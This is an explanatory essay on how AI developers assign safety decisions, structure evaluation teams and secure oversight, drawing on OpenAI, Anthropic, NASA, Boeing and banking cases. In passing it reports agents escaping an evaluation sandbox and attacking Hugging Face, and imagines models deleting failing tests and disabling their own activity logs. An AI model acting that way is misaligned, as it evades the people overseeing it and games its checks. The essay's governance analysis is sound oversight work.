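In this invented example, a developer's head of safety reports to the chief executive. To bring evaluators closer to researchers, the company plans to abolish that post and put the safety teams under the head of research. According to the draft memo, the head of research will take over the head of safety's approvals and responsibility for the safety of released models. The memo also puts the head of product in charge of all changes to live services and divides the evaluators into three groups by type of risk.

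Before announcing anything, the company compares the plan with its list.

| Decision | Holder before (deputy) | Holder under the plan | Finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a training run after an alarm | On-call security engineer (second engineer on the rota) | The same | Sound | None |
| Let a test reach the open internet | Chief security officer (her deputy) | The same | Sound | None |
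| Report a serious incident to the authorities | General counsel (his deputy) | The same | Sound | None |
| Release a model to the public | Chief executive (chief operating officer) | The same | Sound | None |
| Start a large training run | Head of safety (director of evaluations) | Head of research | Same person proposes and approves | Chief executive approves, with the chief operating officer as deputy |
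| Let staff use a new model | Head of safety (director of evaluations) | Head of research | Same person proposes and approves | A new safety approver outside research, with the chief security officer as deputy |
| Restrict a released model | Head of safety (director of evaluations) | Head of research and head of product | Two claimants | Either can restrict; only the safety approver, or her deputy, can lift the restriction |
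| Declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold | Head of safety (director of evaluations) | Nobody | No holder | Director of evaluations, with a senior evaluator as deputy |

Four decisions stay with the same people. The chief executive still approves releases, but used to get advice from a head of safety who did not report to the head of research. The company therefore adds to the list that the director of evaluations sends her advice on a release directly to the chief executive.

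The company fixes the two self-approvals differently because they come up at different rates. It starts a large training run only a few times a year, so the chief executive has time to decide each case on written advice from the director of evaluations. New models and versions reach staff far more often, and if he had to approve those too, he would probably start signing the approvals unread. The company therefore gives them to a new safety approver, who reports to him and has no responsibility for research progress.

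When two people can restrict a released model, each might wait for the other to act, or one might undo the other's restriction. The company still gives this power to both the head of product and the head of research, though choosing one would be simpler. The head of product can act fastest but has the strongest commercial reason not to, and the head of research may understand the danger sooner. Either can impose a restriction, but neither can lift it. Two people can share the power to restrict a model, provided each knows they can act alone.

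A decision that no one is assigned to make is the easiest to miss. The memo transfers the head of safety's approvals, but it leaves out declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, which is a judgement rather than an approval. The written policy still assigns that judgement to a post that will no longer exist. Each of the three evaluation groups would report on its own risk and assume that someone else was assessing the whole model. The company makes the director of evaluations responsible for the judgement and changes the policy before the reorganisation takes effect. Because she will now work under the head of research, the company also has the chief executive set her pay.

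The planners then try out the repaired structure on a scenario. On a Friday night, a test suggests that a new model can break into well-defended systems. The director of evaluations is on holiday, and research staff expect to start using the model on Monday. Her deputy can declare that the model has crossed the threshold, and the safety approver can refuse internal use. But the planners notice a weakness that the table didn't show. The head of research still sets the deputy's pay, so the company extends the pay rule to cover the deputy.

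To some extent, the company has abolished the head of safety and then rebuilt the post in pieces. But the evaluators now sit with the researchers, which was the purpose of the change, and the safety approver has a much smaller job than running a department. If the repairs had returned all four lost decisions to one senior person outside research, the company should have asked whether to keep the old post.

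### Who decides during the change

The repaired structure won't work on the day of the announcement, because successors need time to learn their roles and some posts may still be vacant. The company needs an interim rule. It could let the old holders keep their authority until their successors accept it in writing, or it could rule that nobody may approve an activity while the post responsible for approving it is vacant.

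Keeping the old holders is better when they are still at work and willing to decide. It preserves their knowledge, and the written acceptance gives successors a chance to say they are not ready. It also prevents disputes over exactly when authority passed. But the rule fails if the old holder resigns suddenly or loses access to the company's systems. It can also leave a decision with someone who has already moved to the project that needs the approval, or who no longer wants to argue with colleagues. A successor could delay acceptance indefinitely, so the arrangement needs an end date.

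Treating a vacancy as a refusal protects against those failures and gives impatient executives a reason to fill the post. If OpenAI's releases had depended on the signature of its head of Preparedness, the company would probably have named an acting head within days of the vacancy. It might have chosen whoever was most likely to sign, so the list should include the qualifications that each decision requires.

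The refusal rule works only for permissions. If it applied to the right to stop something, nobody could halt a dangerous run until the company had filled a vacant post. Several people should therefore hold stop authority at all times, especially during a reorganisation. The rule should also exempt changes that only tighten safeguards, because it could otherwise delay an urgent security fix.

The best arrangement is probably a combination in which the old holder decides for a limited period, and the deputy takes over if that person becomes unavailable or has a conflict of interest. If neither is available, no one can give approval, but anyone on the stop list can still halt the activity.

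Other industries also limit temporary arrangements. ONR expects a temporary change to have a defined duration and a plan for ending it, either by returning to the old organisation or by making the new one permanent. It suggests that operators assess prolonged vacancies and absences as organisational changes, since they undermine the assumptions behind the baseline. British banking rules have long let a stand-in cover a senior manager's unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without the regulator's approval. Twelve weeks would be too long at an AI developer, because a stand-in could oversee the whole process from a first warning to a release in that time.

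OpenAI has shown that a developer under commercial pressure can hold work until it meets a requirement. After the Hugging Face incident, Glaese said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new safety requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The work was held because of an unmet standard rather than an empty post, but the default was the same: work waits until the condition is met. Glaese was also responsible for research, so the example doesn't show what would have happened if a separate head of safety had wanted to hold the work and the head of research had wanted to continue.

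### Whether a fast company can afford the check

The strongest practical objection to reviewing a reorganisation before it takes effect is delay. AI developers reorganise often, sometimes because the old structure is failing, and a slow review would leave staff in that structure for longer. People who expect a new manager may also put off decisions or look for another job. The nuclear model looks especially burdensome. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025) is 81 pages long, and ONR usually wants a new nuclear company to have about 12 months' experience of its change procedure before the licensing decision.

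But ONR doesn't ask for the same scrutiny of every change. A like-for-like replacement of a post holder need not trigger the procedure unless several changes affect the same area or someone's responsibilities shift. Sites with lower hazards can use a simpler process. ONR accepts that a new company will not get its organisation right the first time, and wants the procedure to "enable rather than constrain organisational development". AI developers are more like these new companies than like an established power station.

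A developer could adopt three levels of review:

- For a like-for-like successor, a handover note and a written acceptance are enough.
- If a reporting line changes but no decision changes hands, someone outside that line checks the affected rows of the list. This might take a day.
- If the change abolishes a post that holds a decision right, or puts an approver under the person whose proposals they approve, the company does the full comparison with an independent challenge and a scenario. With a current list, a week or two seems realistic.

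These times are guesses, and they depend on already having the list. HSE likewise says that its register of roles saves a company from starting again with every change. Most of the burden falls on the experienced people who have to check the plan and train successors while doing their normal jobs. HSE warns that workload usually rises during a transition, even when the aim is to cut staff.

If small changes get lighter review, a large reorganisation can pass as a series of small ones. A reviewer who saw only one of OpenAI's changes between April 2025 and August 2026 might reasonably have approved it, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for each. Together, the changes affected who ran almost all of the company's safety work. A developer should therefore compare its current list of who decides what with last week's version and also, perhaps every three months, with a fixed earlier version.

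Managers will also be tempted to classify their own changes as minor. ONR expects operators to assess a change by how much harm it could do if they planned or carried it out badly, before counting any precautions. By that test, moving a single approver can deserve a full review, while moving fifty engineers who hold no decision rights and support no safety work may need very little review.

The evidence that these checks prevent accidents is weaker than their long use suggests. HSE bases its case on inspections and on accidents such as the one at Hickson & Welch, not on a comparison of companies that made the checks with companies that did not. A developer could also complete every form and learn nothing. Still, the procedure is worth using without proof from a trial, because the eight-decision comparison would take a few people a few days and would have revealed a decision that nobody was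 responsible for.

HSE recommends a final review six months to a year after a reorganisation, because the effects can be slow to appear. An AI developer needs to start sooner, since on that schedule a review of Scandinaro's appointment could have come after he had stopped leading Preparedness. It should hold its first review as soon as the people newly responsible for decisions have made a real one, or after a month if they haven't. The reviewer can ask who made the decision, what evidence they saw and whether anyone else thought the decision was theirs.

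## Choosing between a central safety team and evaluators spread across teams

A developer can keep its evaluators together in one safety team or spread them across the teams that build and launch models. Where an evaluator works is often confused with who decides her pay, promotion and workload. OpenAI's July 2026 change, which put its safety teams under a vice president of research, altered the reporting line but not necessarily where anyone worked. The record at NASA and Boeing suggests that the reporting line matters more for independence than where evaluators work, and that money matters about as much as the reporting line.

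### The case for spreading them

Mark Chen's case for the OpenAI change, as Zeff reported it, was largely that safety staff should be involved in decisions earlier. Suppose an evaluator notices in the second week of training that a model has learned to delete failing software tests instead of fixing the code. The researchers can change the reward that week. If she first sees the model when it is finished, the company has to retrain it, add a filter or launch it anyway, and by then many people want to launch it.

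OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring reported in August would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he gave the example of OpenAI moving a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. The engineers used Astra to read the code and examine how the systems behaved while running, and they found flaws that they could confirm were real. A reviewer with only the documentation would probably have found fewer.

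Builders who work with evaluators can also make a system easier to check. Brockman said that OpenAI writes its chip designs in a form that can be verified, so its engineers could accept some of a model's optimisations before reading them. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is written reasoning that a monitor can follow. In its November post, OpenAI describes measuring this "monitorability" both during training and before deployment. A researcher who learns early that a training method hides the model's reasoning can still drop the method.

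Spreading evaluators across teams may also make people more likely to act on warnings. In setting out the case for OpenAI's arrangement, TNW observes that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. An evaluator who sits beside the engineer running a job can ask him to stop it. TNW adds that many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the builders for this reason.

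Chen and Brockman have a stake in this choice because an independent safety team could delay the work they are responsible for. Chen runs research, and Brockman leads the product teams and, since July, the strategy for selling the products. A source told Axios that Brockman hoped to overtake Anthropic among business customers. Their argument for keeping safety work close to development may still be right, but that closeness had not been enough earlier in the year. Brockman told Stratechery that some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a highly secure sandbox, an isolated environment for running models, after planning that began in the first quarter of 2026. In July, agents still escaped from the sandbox used for the hacking evaluation.

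### The case for a central team

An evaluator in a product team usually reports to a manager with a launch date. He decides at the end of the year whether she has been constructive, and she knows which results have caused him problems. Even if nobody threatens her, she may start calling a bad result inconclusive, or ask for one more test and let the launch go ahead in the meantime. The manager of a central team has deadlines too, but his success doesn't depend on that launch.

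Evaluators who work on separate teams develop different standards. One may count an attack as successful even if the model needed a hint, while another counts only attacks without hints, so nobody can compare their two models. A central team can hold everyone to one standard and look for dangers that arise from a combination of abilities.

A central team also makes it clear who is responsible for the judgement. Regulators, reporters and the company's own staff could point to a named team afterwards, according to The Next Web. Its article *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that OpenAI had not said who now signs off its capability assessments. Jain manages the people who lead on each risk, but that doesn't mean she signs off the assessments.

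Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI is mainly about priorities. When he resigned, he wrote that the company was long overdue in getting "incredibly serious about the implications of AGI", according to Fortune (2024). In August 2026 he repeated to the Financial Times his complaint that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. But Superalignment, the team he had led, was a separate team, and it was reportedly short of computing power. His experience is good evidence that a separate team is weak without support from senior leadership, but it provides little evidence about whether his staff would have done better inside the research teams.

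Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until October, wants AI companies to rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, because AI developers work with far less redundancy. Aviation and spaceflight organisations have decades of experience in choosing between a central safety staff and one spread across teams, though they gained much of it by making the wrong choice.

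### NASA's safety staff before Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could freeze the rubber seals in the rocket joints. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, company executives and Marshall managers rejected their calls for a delay.

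The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that no safety representative took part in that discussion, that nobody had thought to invite one, and that the team making the key decisions during the countdown didn't have one either. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

The commission partly blamed reporting lines. At Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center, the safety offices worked under the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. NASA had also cut their staff while it was trying to launch more often. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission described the safety programme of the Apollo moon landings as "extensive and redundant" but said it had become ineffective by 1986. The commission recommended a new safety office at headquarters, independent of the flight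 programmes, whose head would report directly to the head of NASA.

Both sides of the argument about AI evaluators can cite this case. The manufacturer's own engineers understood the seals best, so being close to the work did give them the knowledge. But their warning got no further than managers who were under pressure to launch. The Presidential Commission criticised a management structure that let flight safety problems bypass key shuttle managers.

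NASA created the headquarters office. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Another seven people died. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff lacked money, people, independence and authority, and they often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do the analysis. They attended meetings during Columbia's flight but said little about the foam.

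The second accident is more useful to an AI developer because by then NASA had a separate safety office. That office set policy, but the safety organisation still depended on the shuttle programme for its resources, so the programme was in effect funding its own oversight. Warwick, reporting on the findings for FlightGlobal, noted that NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

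The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) proposed an independent engineering authority that would own the space shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said. The headquarters safety office would get its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. The board also predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes.

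NASA eventually settled on an arrangement it calls technical authority. Engineers and safety specialists work alongside a project, but the project does not fund their oversight role, and their authority comes from the head of the agency through a separate chain. If they disagree with the project manager, they can take the disagreement up that chain.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

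The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs and carry out inspections on its behalf, because it has far too few engineers to do all the work itself and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft better. The FAA used to appoint these representatives, and they answered to it. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed its own under Organization Designation Authorization. They worked among the colleagues whose designs they were approving, and Boeing managers set their pay. Evaluators at an AI developer are in much the same position when they are placed in product teams and product managers control their careers.

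Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft included results from a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Of those who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also described cases in which these representatives knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. The survey cannot show that pressure changed a particular approval, but Boeing had the results almost two years before the first crash.

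Congress kept the scheme in 2020 but tightened its rules and ordered a review by an independent expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing's restructuring of the unit's management had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation, because managers could still retaliate through a representative's salary or place in the order of furloughs. Senior managers also viewed Boeing's safety culture more favourably than other employees did.

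An AI developer should probably expect more pressure on its evaluators than Boeing's figures suggest. Boeing's representatives had the backing of a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft. An evaluator at an AI company usually has only the company's own rules, and the executives who want the launch may be able to change those rules.

### Who checks the checkers

Large companies, especially banks, often divide this work under a framework called the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line is the people who build and sell the models, and they manage the risks of their own work. The second line is specialists in risk, security, law or ethics, who set standards and both advise and challenge the builders. The third line is internal auditors, who examine whether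 the other two groups are doing their jobs and report to the board.

An evaluator who works within a team is judging her own work if she helps to fix a model and then evaluates it. A developer can deal with this by having someone else judge any safeguard she helped to design.

Schuett made a fuller case for the auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He argues that dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that AI developers do not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. A board that hears only from the executives who manage the risk cannot tell whether their account is right, and auditors can give it a second one. Schuett also wants companies to coordinate internal audit with outside reviewers, which should reduce both duplicated work and gaps that each side assumes the other has covered.

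Auditors might take the last ten models that the company approved for staff use and check whether the required tests came before the approval, whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing a score, and who decided when the usual approver was away. They wouldn't rerun the tests themselves, such as those for biological danger. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) defines assurance as evidence-backed statements that a company's governance, risk management and controls work, and finds that assurance in frontier AI is still largely confined to narrow technical domains. A developer may therefore have precise figures for a model's hacking ability but no evidence on whether its own approval process works.

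The company also has to decide whether to employ the auditors or hire an outside firm. Employees learn the systems and can re-examine them at short notice, which matters when the company keeps reorganising. An outside firm depends less on the executives it examines, but it will need time to understand the work and access to valuable secrets. A small developer could reasonably employ one senior auditor and hire specialists for each review.

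Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise an ineffective practice. The last limit may be the hardest to fix for now, because few people understand both auditing and model evaluation. An auditor who cannot tell a good test from a bad one may end up checking only that the forms were signed.

Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the "three lines of defence" model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The model had blurred responsibility, and staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Checkers can also make things worse if builders become careless because they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. These problems are a good reason to settle who owns each decision before adding auditors,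 but a weaker reason to do without auditors. The banks' auditors apparently failed because they lacked status, which a board can give them.

### What Microsoft and Meta did

Microsoft tried spreading its staff across teams before OpenAI did. Its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven and transferred most of the others. An executive told staff that the central group was handing its responsibilities to the product teams and was "evolving" rather than going away. Five months later Microsoft laid off the remaining members, the newsletter Platformer reported.

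Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. In 2024 the company counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time, and the total had grown since the layoffs. But a former member of the ethics team told Platformer that the team's closure had left a gap in how Microsoft looked at product design as a whole, and more people in separate product teams would not necessarily close it. Under a framework Microsoft published in 2025, the executives in charge of AI governance receive a risk assessment and a recommendation for its most capable models. So, at least on paper, the company now combines work spread across teams with a central decision.

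Meta's Responsible AI team, set up in 2019, reportedly had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could act. In November 2023 Meta broke up the team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products, according to The Information. Because the team was central but had little power, Meta may have lost less independent oversight than the closure suggests.

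In October 2025 Meta also cut jobs among the staff who reviewed its products for privacy and regulatory risk, saying that automated checks could take over routine decisions. Those reviewers mostly dealt with ordinary product changes, so the cuts are weak evidence about Meta's testing for catastrophic risk. That testing has since become more pressing. By August 2026, CTech was citing reports that models from Meta and Anthropic had behaved much like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta and five other companies promised the White House the following month that they would "self-police", which makes strong internal review at Meta more important.

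Microsoft dispersed a central team and then cut what was left. The two steps may be unrelated, because the second came during a layoff of 10,000 people. But evaluators spread across teams are easier to cut by accident, because each product head can drop one post for sensible local reasons while nobody adds up the losses. A developer that spreads out its evaluators should have one person who tracks the total number of evaluators and must agree before any team removes a post.

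### A mixed design

A developer can seat evaluators with the builders and have them report to a separate manager, because the arguments for closeness are mostly about where evaluators work, while those for independence are mostly about who has power over them. The launch owner, the executive responsible for releasing a model, then has no say over the evaluators' careers, and they can appeal that executive's decisions to someone else. This works only if the company states explicitly who holds which powers.

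| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Day-to-day priorities, within an agreed test plan | The head of the team where the evaluator sits |
| Which tests are compulsory, and what counts as a failure | A small central evaluation group |
| Pay, promotion and the order of layoffs | An evaluation manager outside research and product |
| The evaluators' budget and computing power | The central group, with an amount fixed in advance |
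| The judgement on a whole model, across all risks | One named member of the central group |
| The decision on an appeal | An approver with no responsibility for the launch |

The Boeing case is the reason for the layoff order, and the Columbia case is the reason for the separate budget. Because of the Challenger case, there should also be a rule that a launch meeting cannot approve anything unless an evaluator attends or has sent a written view.

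Suppose a developer has 30 evaluators in six teams. On a Tuesday, one of them finds that a new coding agent switched off its own activity log in 3 of 200 trial runs. The launch owner considers this rare and wants to release the agent on Thursday. The evaluator records her objection, and the release has to wait. Her evaluation manager has one working day to support the objection or explain in writing why he doesn't. If he supports it or doesn't reply, the objection goes to the approver, who hears both sides and decides within another day. If he rejects it, she can still take it to the approver herself.

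The approver might allow the release if the engineers move the log somewhere the agent cannot reach. That would show the benefit of the arrangement, because an evaluator who works with the engineers probably knows whether they can move the log by Friday, while a distant reviewer might only have been able to reject the release.

Under this arrangement, thirty evaluators might need three managers and a central group of four, so the company would pay seven people who mostly don't run tests. Each evaluator also has two bosses with different demands. Appeals cause a delay of a day or two even when the evaluator turns out to be wrong, and competitors may use that time. A developer with five evaluators is too small to support this arrangement. It should probably keep them in one team, under a manager outside research, and have them spend most of the week with the builders.

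The separate manager also sees little of the evaluator's daily work. If he asks the launch owner how she is doing, the appraisal brings back the pressure that the design was supposed to remove. He can read her reports himself, watch some of her tests and ask another evaluator to repeat one. When he does consult the builders, he should ask whether her findings were accurate and clear, not whether she was easy to work with.

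After a year of working closely with a team, even a well-protected evaluator may want its model to succeed as much as the team does. The company can rotate evaluators between teams to limit this, but each move loses some of the close knowledge that justified putting them there. Moving a few at a time, perhaps every 18 months, seems a tolerable compromise. It also helps if the central group repeats a sample of tests, because this could catch a softened result whatever the cause.

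Stock is harder to deal with than salary, because an evaluator who owns shares gains from a successful launch no matter who sets her pay. The company could pay evaluators more in cash and less in stock, but that costs money now and may make the job less attractive when the share price is rising.

The mixed design is weakest against pressure from the chief executive, because the launch owner and the evaluation manager usually both report to that person, directly or through others. A chief executive who wants to keep to a release date can overrule the approver, replace the evaluation manager or move the whole central group under research.

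## Giving oversight a basis that managers cannot remove alone

A chief executive who can replace the evaluation manager can undo even a careful reporting line. To prevent that, a developer has to give overseers some powers that the chief executive can't change without someone else's agreement. The table compares the four main ways to do this.

| Basis | Who can change it | How fast | Who would know |
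|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Executives, usually with the board's approval | As soon as they agree | Staff, and the public if the company publishes the new text |
| Board committee or trust | The board, or for a trust whoever its founding documents name | One meeting, or a shareholder vote | Directors, and outsiders only if someone tells them |
| Binding agreement | Both parties together, or a court | Weeks to months | The other party, and the public if the text is public |
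| Law | Legislators, or a court that strikes it down | Months to years | Everyone |

A rule that is slow to change protects an overseer, but it also preserves mistakes. A developer should probably keep its test thresholds in a policy, because staff have to revise them as methods improve. It can make it harder to change who the overseers are, what they can stop and who can remove them.

### How far a company can change its own policy

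Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development of a model if its safeguards were inadequate. A new edition without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. The company replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

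Those reasons may be good, and a company should be able to change a promise it believes has become harmful. But an evaluator who had counted on the pledge to stop a training run could no longer cite it. Under the 2025 edition, changes to the policy didn't need agreement from anyone outside Anthropic's own structure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed them, and the board approved them after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

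The change was at least public, whereas a company that quietly moves an approver to another department may not have to revise its policy.

### What OpenAI agreed with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, made their consent conditional on a series of commitments. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It calls the result a substantial improvement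 on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

Several of the commitments protect the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman would lead the committee himself. In September 2024 the board gave it broader powers, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair.

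The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the California Attorney General's Office and OpenAI lets the committee require safeguards for a model and halt its release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's power therefore doesn't depend on the Preparedness Framework, which the company can rewrite. The nonprofit and the company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. When the company's directors decide such matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

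The chair must be a director of the nonprofit and cannot be a director of the company. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about safety and security.

The duty to notify the state varies with the change:

- The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum period.
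- It must give at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control of the company or to a charter amendment that materially weakens its own rights.
- OpenAI has to send California any material amendment to the contract with the approval right "promptly", which seems to allow notice after the event.
- Delaware gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

A requirement to give notice does not by itself block a change, but OpenAI also promised California that the committee would keep its power to halt releases. Removing that power would therefore probably break the agreement even if OpenAI gave notice. The Superior Court in San Francisco would settle the dispute, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. A chief executive who wanted a weaker committee would need the nonprofit's board to cooperate and the attorney general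 not to sue.

The agreement is less clear about work before release. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, and its approval right may cover a training run or internal use. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle this. California's conditions don't mention the head of safety, the Safety Advisory Group or the number of evaluators, so OpenAI could apparently put its safety teams under a vice president of research in July 2026 without notifying the state. Delaware's wording is broader, but it probably refers to boards and shareholder rights.

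The nonprofit could also give up control. It can appoint the company's directors only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board may choose to surrender those shares. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Not For Private Gain (2026) asks the company to confirm that the nonprofit's powers and the committee's contract will survive the sale.

### What the committee is known to have done

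In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He added that its questions and requests for data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. The part of his testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes doesn't give dates for the two requests, so they may have come before 2026 or even before the restructuring.

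There is no public evidence that the committee ordered a halt in 2026, and its part in the August pauses is unknown. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders learned of the two delays because Kolter had to testify in someone else's lawsuit. OpenAI could instead publish a count of the committee's interventions, and a one-sentence reason for each, in the annual public report that the California agreement requires.

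### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its outside overseers power over its board instead of over individual models. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors after consulting the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

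The trustees can't stop a model's release themselves. If they considered one reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, and that could take longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release.

A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic did not give the figures in its 2023 description. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that without those figures, outsiders could not tell how much real authority the trust had.

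The trust is the stronger check on a chief executive once it controls a majority of the board, because its directors can then dismiss him. OpenAI's committee is better suited to a dispute over one model, because it can hold back the model's release without replacing anyone. A developer that wanted both checks could let an independent trust choose the members of a committee with its own power to stop work.

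### What current rules require

Most current rules let each company design its own oversight, and only the European code clearly addresses changes that weaken that oversight.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Internal governance | Does a reorganisation trigger an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a framework that covers their internal governance, and comply with it | Only if it leads to a material change in the framework, which the company must publish with its reasons within 30 days |
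| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce against these developers since August 2026 | Defined responsibilities for oversight, risk management and independent checks, with enough people, money, computing power and information | Yes, if the company has reason to believe that the change will materially undermine its framework or its compliance with it |
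| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A published framework, broadly as in California | Probably on the same terms as in California |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No known duty |

Under SB 53, the wording of a company's framework affects how freely its managers can reorganise. If the framework names the director of evaluations as the person who approves internal use, the company can't abolish that post without amending the framework or breaking it. If the framework mentions only a review by "senior leadership", managers can reorganise without doing either. A lawyer might consider a vacancy in OpenAI's Head of Preparedness post immaterial, because others also have the right to propose amendments.

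SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation also give companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain point out that the governance framework omits the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level. It also doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. The older Preparedness Framework remains company policy, so OpenAI has kept these promises, but in the form that is easiest to withdraw. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California.

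California has other means of enforcement. For example, SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, and the state based its November lawsuit on public-nuisance law, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The EU code is the most useful of these rules for someone trying to protect an evaluation team. A signatory must state in its framework who is responsible for each part of managing the risk, and must give those people adequate resources. If it dissolved the only group able to interpret its biological tests, it could hardly claim that its framework was unaffected, so it would have to reassess the framework, make any necessary changes and send the updated text to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The code's weakness is that the company itself first judges whether a change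 is serious enough to require this.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's act closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives the January start date. Companies should check the final text and legal status of Illinois's SB 315 before assigning duties under it.

The White House accord comes closest to requiring a committee like OpenAI's. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes, September 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, but no court can enforce it, so an overseer can do little more than remind the chief executive that he signed it. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cited its commitments under it when announcing its first embedded assessments, as ITPro reported.

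### The rule for removing a bank's chief risk officer

Banks also employ people whose job includes opposing profitable plans, such as the chief risk officer. *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), published by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, recommends that the board or its risk committee approve this officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget, and any other change to the position. If the bank removes the officer, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The Committee sets standards for national regulators, and these principles become binding only where those regulators adopt them.

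Most of this would transfer to an AI developer, and requiring board approval would add almost no burden. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have moved Aleksander Mądry out of Preparedness in 2024 on a manager's decision alone, and it would have had to announce the change itself. It would also have had to say in summer 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team, which could have prevented much of the argument over whether the team still existed.

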